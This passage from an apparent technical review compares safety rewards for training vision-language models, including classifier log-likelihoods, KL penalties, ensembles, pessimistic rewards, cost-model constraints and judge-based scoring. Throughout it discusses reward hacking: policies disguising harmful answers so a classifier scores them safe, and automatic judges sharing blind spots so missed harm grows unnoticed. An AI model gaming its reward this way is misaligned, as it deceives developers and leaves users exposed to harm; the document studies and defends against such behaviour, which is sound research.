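These safety rewards were rules, not classifier probabilities, so applying the results to the log-likelihood reward is an inference. It seems strongest for problems that arise from what the reward does not measure. For example, a classifier that checks only the verdict does not constrain the explanation, just as the outcome-only rule does not. The results on keyword matching are less relevant, because a learned classifier can take a sentence's meaning into account and is probably harder to satisfy with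 a list of objects.

### Larger policies and better judges

Yao and colleagues found less reward hacking in larger models under every reward they tested on the safety task, although one might expect a larger policy to be better at exploiting its reward. Their larger models may have been better at telling risky requests from benign ones, which would reduce the need to refuse when unsure.

Wang found no consistent effect of policy size. With the 7B judge, the larger policy reached the main hacking threshold sooner, but there was no difference at a lower threshold. With a 3B judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach that lower threshold. The quality of the judge mattered more. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, hacking was less severe when the judge was better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the policies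 hacked the larger judge less. The 7B judge still accepted about half of wrong answers late in training.

### Whether the flat top of the log-likelihood helps

The log-likelihood is nearly flat for good answers, so the policy gains little reward by adding more safe-sounding phrases to an answer that already passes. At β = 0.1, making an answer with q = 0.99 look even safer multiplies its weight at the optimum by at most 1.11.

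An unlimited reward lacks this protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that if extremely high rewards are not rare enough, the average reward can grow without limit even if the policy stays very close to the reference model. This cannot happen with log q, which is never above zero. Fu and colleagues also found that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced hacking in text-only training.

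But the reward's flat top cannot correct an answer that the classifier wrongly scores as safe. Suppose a harmful answer has q = 0.01. Disguising it so that it scores 0.99 raises the reward by 4.60, as much as replacing it with a safe answer that scores 0.99. If the safe answer scores only 0.95, the disguised one has a slight advantage, which at β = 0.01 multiplies its relative weight by 62. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, identifies this kind of reversed ranking as the source of reward hacking.

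Lee and colleagues measured how much harm a classifier misses in this way. They used two reference judges that never supplied the reward to identify harmful answers, then counted those that Jev had classified as safe with at least 93% confidence. The table shows the change from the first 50 steps to the second half of training for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3Guard as the reference judge.

| Reward | Run | Share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed | Confidently passed harm, as a share of all answers to harmful prompts |
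|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability | 2 | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's hard label | 1 | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's hard label | 2 | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In most of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, training reduced the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, so missed harm made up a larger share of what remained. The total amount of missed harm still fell in all 11 runs. With the hard label as the reward, the amount of missed harm grew. Attack success on HarmBench fell in both hard-label runs, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed this increase.

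A reward that is flat near q = 1 is therefore not enough, since the hard label is the flattest there. The log-likelihood behaves almost like the probability near q = 1 and might give similar results, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. The results also depended on the judge. When WildGuard's probability was the reward, missed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other according to the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, but barely changed according to Qwen3Guard.

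All of these amounts are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of answers from late in two of the probability runs. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, they judged only 13% to be harmful.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which developers tested the classifier. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary reward model to train a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 40.2% of the time with a KL penalty and 7.2% without one. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the answers.

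*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a small KL divergence keeps hacking rare only if the reference model already hacks rarely. If 1% of the reference model's answers exploit the classifier, a divergence of 0.1 allows that share to rise to about 8%, and a divergence of 1 allows about 36%. At 9.2, the divergence in the successful summary run, behaviour that the reference model shows once in 10,000 answers could appear in every answer. This did not happen in that run, but the KL divergence alone could not have ruled it out.

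A strong penalty also limits what the policy can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore proposes steering the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate, instead of keeping it near its starting point. The method penalises large reward gradients, on the theory that rewards are more accurate where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens.

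### A judge kept out of training

A second judge can reveal reward hacking if its scores stop rising while the training classifier's scores keep rising. This works only if the second judge makes different mistakes from the classifier, and safety judges often make the same ones. Of 267 human-labelled harmful answers, the judge Jev confidently rated 30 as safe. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. Lee and colleagues estimate that Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them if its errors were independent of Jev's.

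The human check found 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Two stronger judges, the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them. These cases were hard for people too. The two annotators had low agreement (kappa = 0.21), and they never agreed that a confidently passed answer was harmful.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding a second judge to the training. When Jev was unsure about an answer to a harmful prompt, GPT-4o mini decided the reward. This gave no clear improvement in safety, and Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard was 50% and 39%, compared with 26% and 16% without the second judge. GPT-4o mini had flagged 58% of the harmless answers among the uncertain cases. It also never received the answers that Jev confidently passed, which matter most for reward hacking.

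Developers who consult a judge often may keep the settings and checkpoints that it happens to score highly, so the judge can gradually lose its independence. Labelling a fresh sample of answers by hand avoids the mistakes that automatic judges share, but the low agreement between annotators shows that developers need clear rules for borderline cases.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several classifiers so that the policy has to exploit errors in more than one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the classifiers' errors are independent and average zero, the loss from reward hacking shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of classifiers. Averaging does not reduce errors that the classifiers share. If the errors of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four classifiers reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21%, and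 averaging infinitely many reduces it by only 29%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that experiments from 2023 and 2024 showed that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when the reward models already differ before fine-tuning, but that errors the models share remain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of four language models to compute a reward very similar to the log-likelihood. Each model judged every solution to a mathematics problem, and the reward was their average log-probability of "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

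Averaging logarithms has an advantage over averaging probabilities, because one classifier that detects harm can lower the reward substantially. Suppose three safety classifiers give a harmful answer a probability q = 0.99 of being safe and the fourth gives it 0.01. The average probability is 0.75, which still suggests a fairly safe answer, but the average log-likelihood is −1.16, equivalent to a single classifier with q = 0.31. However, a classifier that wrongly flags a safe answer can lower the reward just as much.

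### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic reward is lower when the true score is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the formula

r_pess = −b log E[exp(−r / b)]

where the average runs over the plausible values of the reward r, and a smaller b makes the result more pessimistic. With r = log q and b = 1, this becomes −log E[1/q], the logarithm of the harmonic mean of the probabilities. For the four classifiers in the last example, it is −3.25, so the one dissenting classifier counts for much more than in a plain average. If all four misread the answer in the same way, they show no disagreement and the formula has nothing to correct.

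Xu and colleagues make a single reward model pessimistic through further training. Their method repeatedly samples 64 answers, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a reference answer. At the same time, the reward model must still fit the human preferences in its training data. In the summary experiment, the results were:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
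|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic model made the KL penalty unnecessary, and the policy could move much further from its starting point without its performance collapsing. But its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a penalty. The method did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 91.8. All of these experiments used preference data, and none tested safety or images. In safety training, a pessimistic classifier might favour familiar refusals over unusual but helpful answers, because it would be less certain about those answers.

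### Retraining the classifier on new answers

Developers can also update the classifier as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced over-optimisation in simulations that used a stronger reward model in place of people. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach, although it gave the policy less freedom to improve.

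Correcting a reward model does not always require new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on its existing data but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's new answers and led to a higher final reward than ordinary PPO. However, reweighting cannot help with a kind of answer that never appears in the old data, and an exploit the policy has just discovered may be of that kind.

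If developers know what kind of mistake a reward model makes, they can try to repair it directly. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good answer and a flawed one written to look equally good. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion. Their repair method takes a few pairs that fool the model, finds the directions in its internal vectors that separate flawed answers from good ones, and removes those directions from its final scoring layer. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21 points, 14 more than with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired models, so a policy trained on them might still find other flaws.

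Retraining should be fairly cheap for a label-matched classifier like Qu and colleagues'. People could label a few hundred answers from the partly trained policy, focusing on those with a high q, where successful exploits end up. The retrained classifier also needs new tests, since its probabilities may have shifted. These can be cheap too. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test answers for 14 cents.

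## Other sources of safety reward for vision-language models

The log-likelihood, the probability and the hard label all rescale the output of one classifier. Other VLM safety papers from 2025 and 2026 change what the reward measures. Some use preferences between answers. Others check safety tags that the VLM writes, grade its reasoning, or reward it for inspecting the right part of the image.

### Cost models trained on preferences and safety labels

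*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to score a VLM's answers: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Both learned from pairs of answers to the same image and question, with separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The cost model also learned from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design for text-only models.

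Let C be the cost, y_w the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − k [ log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(y_l)) ]

where k sets the weight of the second part. That part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose probability of "unsafe" is σ(C). A cost model trained on it alone would output the logit of "unsafe", with the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. The log-likelihood reward for "safe" would then be log σ(−C). For example, a cost of 2 means an 88% probability of "unsafe" and a reward of −2.13.

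The first part adds information that the labels lack. If one answer hints at how to pick a lock and another gives full instructions, both may be labeled "unsafe", but the pair also records which is worse. The same applies to safe answers. The safety scale in Ji and colleagues' dataset runs from −3 to 3, with basic refusals at 0 or 1 and refusals that give fuller warnings and advice at 2 or 3. A cost model can therefore learn to rate an explained refusal as safer than a bare one, a distinction that safe/unsafe labels alone don't train a classifier to make. However, σ(C) may no longer be a calibrated probability, because the pairs also affect the scale of C.

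Dai and colleagues tested whether the pairs matter by using a safety classifier's logits as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. This was one comparison on a text-only model, with GPT-4 as the judge, but it is the most direct evidence against a plain classifier reward. For unsafe answers, the log-likelihood is almost equal to the logit, so it would probably share the problem.

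Cost models need a lot of data. With 5,000 pairs, Ji and colleagues' cost model ranked 54.5% of test pairs correctly, barely better than chance. It reached 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000. Its accuracy on the safe/unsafe labels rose from 66% to 88% and then 90%. The helpfulness model needed less data, reaching 82% with 5,000 pairs.

### A constraint in place of a fixed weight

With two scores, developers can train on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the harmfulness score, but they have to find the right multiple. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and the best two, 1 and 2, still did worse than training with a constraint on harmfulness.

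A constraint sets a limit on the average cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness score and d is a safety margin. Training maximizes R − λC, where C is the cost, and adjusts λ along the way. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Over three rounds of training, each with new data, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%.

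The method was less stable with images. Ji and colleagues found that λ could grow until the model collapsed, so they capped it. With the cap, different starting values of λ all led to win rates of about 70% for both helpfulness and safety on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. However, λ quickly reached the cap and stayed there for part of the training, when the cap acted as a fixed weight, so developers still have to choose the cap.

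GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers safer and more helpful than the original's for all three base models on all five benchmarks. The safety gains were moderate. On the project's own benchmark, the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B won 58% of safety comparisons and 77% of helpfulness comparisons, while the version trained with PPO on safety alone won 96% of safety comparisons.

A limit on the average also allows very safe answers to offset unsafe ones. If half the answers have a cost of −4 and half have +4, the average is zero, even though the answers at +4 are almost certainly unsafe. The margin d reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two text-only successors with stricter constraints. One requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

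A classifier's probability is easier to interpret as a cost, because the average of a calibrated probability is the expected share of harmful answers. Han used this to give a VLM two budgets, one for harmful help and one for refusals of benign requests, each set at 10%. If the classifier's average is too high by b, the true rate must fall to 10% − b to meet the budget. Han's open scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model, overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal budget would have required a true rate of −6%. The λ for that budget kept rising, although the model refused only 2% of benign requests.

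About 200 labelled answers per question were enough to reduce the scorer's bias to around one percentage point. Han applied the correction only to the constraint and its penalty. The base reward kept the raw scores because the correction gives some different answers the same score. The rate of harmful answers on new prompts fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% under an uncorrected budget and 8.9% under ordinary GRPO. Part of this improvement may come from greater caution, because refusals of 100 new benign requests rose from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO to 4%.

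GRPO can also make a constraint useless. For a harmful prompt, Han's uncorrected reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the probability of harm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so λ can rise without changing the policy. With this normalisation, even the corrected budget left harm at 10.2%. Normalising each objective separately before applying λ avoids the problem, as does not dividing by the standard deviation.

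This experiment suggests that a developer with a good classifier may not need a full cost model to use a constraint. The log-likelihood is a poor choice for the constraint because its average does not correspond to any rate and can be dominated by a few extreme penalties. Developers could use log q in the reward and the calibrated probability in the constraint.

### Rules checked against safety tags

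Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, removed the learned scorer from training. Their VLM describes the image and then writes three tags, which state whether the image, the text and the combination are safe. It must then refuse if it tagged the combination unsafe, and help otherwise. The reward is

R = F × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × B)

- F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise.
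- T is 0 if the tag for the combination is wrong. If it is right, T is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two tags that is also right.
- B is 1 if the tag for the combination is right and the model correctly refuses or helps. Otherwise it is 0.

The reward can take seven values. It is always 0 if the tag for the combination is wrong, between 0.25 and 0.5 if a correct tag is followed by the wrong action, and at least 0.75 if both are correct.

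As in Qu and colleagues' design, the labels are attached to the prompts, but they are more detailed. GPT-5 rated the image, the text and their combination in each training example from 0 to 10. Rong and colleagues then discarded examples with middling ratings or low confidence, which left about 3,000. Scoring an answer takes almost no compute because it needs only text matching, but the VLM has to write a long analysis before each answer.

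The reward directly addresses requests whose danger depends on the image and text together, such as the question about serving the spoiled dish. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score on SIUO, a benchmark of such requests, rose from 86.5 to 94.3 out of 100. Its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 21% to 20%, and its general ability did not suffer. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on VLGuard, an existing safety dataset, raised its refusal rate on harmless requests to 95% and severely damaged its general ability. It is unclear whether the untrained model received the same step-by-step instructions as the trained one. If it did not, the instructions could explain some of the safety gain.

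This approach does not use classifier probabilities, which can be miscalibrated, and its penalties are bounded. But it detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". An answer that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions would pass as a refusal, and so would a helpful answer that includes "it is unsafe to leave the pan unattended". The rules also do not check whether the description of the image is true. Like a hard label, the reward can give every answer in a group the same score.

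### Scoring the reasoning

*SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter VLM as a judge. The judge writes a short assessment, then scores the reasoning and the answer separately, each from 1 to 10. Safety awareness makes up 40% of the reasoning score, while logic and use of image evidence make up 25% each. The answer score depends mainly on correctness, completeness and usefulness.

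Under the judge's fixed rules, dangerous guidance without specific precautions also gets 1 for both scores. Made-up facts limit both scores to 4, and a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer limits one to 3 and the other to 4. The judge covers much of what the classifier likelihood misses, including invented visual evidence, empty refusals and unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer. *SafeCap* uses a simpler judge that rates usefulness and risk.

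When the judge finds an answer unsafe, the VLM has to explain what was wrong and write a corrected answer. Training rewards the explanation and correction but does not directly penalise the original answer. The VLM learns to recognise and repair its mistakes, which may also teach it to avoid them. Every prompt can provide a useful example, even if all the first attempts were unsafe.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved with each part of the method. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

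| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Answer score only | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| Reasoning score only | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| Both scores | 63.8% | 75.2% |
| Both scores and corrections | 70.2% | 79.0% |

The safety figure counts only responses with the highest rating, described in the evaluation as a refusal that explains the risks and offers safe alternatives. A bare refusal does not count, so the untrained model's score of 35.8% does not mean that all its other answers were harmful. Part of the gain may reflect a better style of refusal.

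This reward probably takes the most compute of the group. Two of the eight GPUs only ran the judge, and each unsafe answer needed a correction and a second assessment. To select 10,000 training prompts from about 159,000, Yi and colleagues also had seven VLMs answer each candidate three times, which produced roughly 3.3 million answers. The prompts needed no safety labels, but the judge had been trained on preference data.

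The judge's scores are also sensitive to its instructions. On one benchmark, the trained model's helpfulness was 25.9% with simpler instructions and 85.3% with the weighted criteria, compared with 58.4% for the untrained model. Because the scores are not probabilities, developers cannot calibrate them the way they would a classifier's. The policy can also still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

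### Rewards for finding the hazard

In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a VLM for looking at the right part of an image, to help it notice small dangers. They generated 1,200 images of laboratories, homes, workplaces and scenes with weapons, each with a small or partly hidden hazard. In a typical example, the image shows a bottle with a smudged acid label, and the user asks whether the contents can be used like water. The VLM can zoom in on parts of the image before it answers.

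The reward has three parts:

- **Evidence (0.3).** The model earns this if CLIP finds the enlarged region similar enough to one of the hazard terms listed for the image.
- **Format (0.1).** The model earns this only if it used the zoom tool correctly and also earned the evidence reward.
- **Explanation (0.6).** A 7-billion-parameter language model checks whether the answer names a listed hazard and explains why it is dangerous.

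An answer that finds the hazard but doesn't explain it can therefore earn 0.4, and one that explains it without zooming can earn 0.6. Each training image needs a list of its hazards, which is more specific than a safety label but simpler than a drawn outline. The CLIP comparison takes little compute, but the judge also generates a short verdict for each answer, and the policy may take several turns to inspect the image.

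All the open-model baselines used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Access to the zoom tool without this training helped only modestly:

| Method | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| With zoom tool | 60.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Reflection and correction in text | 88.2% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Full reward | 91.4% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |

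The third method, a version of Yi and colleagues' corrections without a reward for finding the hazard, achieved most of the improvement. The full reward's lead is 3 to 6 percentage points, or only two or three images per category if each test set has about 60. Removing the explanation reward lowered accuracy much more than removing the evidence reward did.

Of these rewards, only the evidence reward directly checks where the model looked, which makes it the most promising for small visual hazards. It still depends on CLIP, whose similarity scores can reflect the general scene instead of the danger. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 85.6%. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a reward with an unreliable visual check did worse than a reward without a visual check.

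The judge never receives the image, so it cannot detect an invented detail that matches the hazard list. The test images also seem to all contain hazards, so a model that learned to warn about everything could do well. Xu and colleagues do not report how often their model raised false alarms.

### What each reward needs

| Source | What the reward scores | Labels | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
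| Qu and colleagues | The verdict in the answer | A safety label for each image and 480 labelled answers | One pass through a small classifier |
| Han | Harm, refusal and usefulness | Harmful or benign for each prompt, and about 200 answers per question for calibration | One or two questions to a scorer |
| Ji and colleagues | Safety and helpfulness | At least 10,000 answer pairs for a usable cost model, with safety labels | One pass through each of two 7-billion-parameter models |
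| Rong and colleagues | Safety tags and whether the model refused | Three tags for each of about 3,000 prompts | Text matching |
| Yi and colleagues | The quality of the reasoning and answer | None for the prompts, but preference data for the judge | A written assessment, and a second one after a correction |
| Xu and colleagues | The region inspected and the explanation | Hazard terms for each image | A CLIP comparison and a short verdict from a judge |

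The classifier likelihood needs no preference data, and Qu and colleagues' classifier is far smaller than the judges in the other methods. For a fixed-target reward, developers can start with an existing guard model. Unlike text matching, a classifier can recognise a refusal or a warning in unfamiliar wording, and it usually gives different scores to answers that a rule would score the same.

These advantages matter most when the classifier has an easy task, such as recognising a verdict, or when a developer has little money for annotation. They matter less when the main problem is false explanations or missed visual details, because better probabilities cannot make up for information the classifier does not use. Developers could also combine the methods, for example by training a VLM with SafeGRPO's tags but replacing SafeGRPO's keyword check for refusals with a classifier.

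### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The published scores cannot be used to determine which reward is best, because papers use different metrics even when the benchmark has the same name. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, Rong and colleagues give the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking a score of 91, which is an average safety rating. Yi and colleagues give the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B a score of 57, which is the share of top ratings. Ji and colleagues measure win rates against the untrained model, so every untrained model scores 50.

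Yi and colleagues also compare their own 7-billion-parameter model with a Safe RLHF-V model. Their average safety scores are 81.9% and 45.5%, respectively. However, Yi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL, while the Safe RLHF-V model started from the older Qwen2-VL. The comparison leaves out the original Qwen2-VL, so readers cannot tell from it how much Safe RLHF-V improved that model.

A fair experiment would start every method from the same VLM and use the same training prompts, algorithm, number of sampled answers and total computing time. Researchers would also need to tune the KL penalty and reward weights equally carefully for each method. They could give every method its preferred dataset to show what each can achieve, but giving each the same annotation budget would be more useful to a developer choosing between them. For example, a cost model might be a poor choice for a developer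 who can afford only 5,000 labels, even if it is the best one with 30,000.

Han's study is a good example for the evaluation to follow, although it compared ways to enforce a safety budget rather than sources of reward. It held the scorer, base reward and safety budget fixed, repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and tested every model on the same harmful and benign prompts. The main judge did not supply the reward, although its labels were used to fit the calibration. A second judge took the images as input, and a person labelled 200 answers without knowing either judge's verdict.

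A comparison of reward sources would also need images with small hazards and nearly identical harmless versions, to test for both missed dangers and false alarms. Human raters should check the explanations as well as the verdicts, because explanations are where the more expensive rewards could help most.
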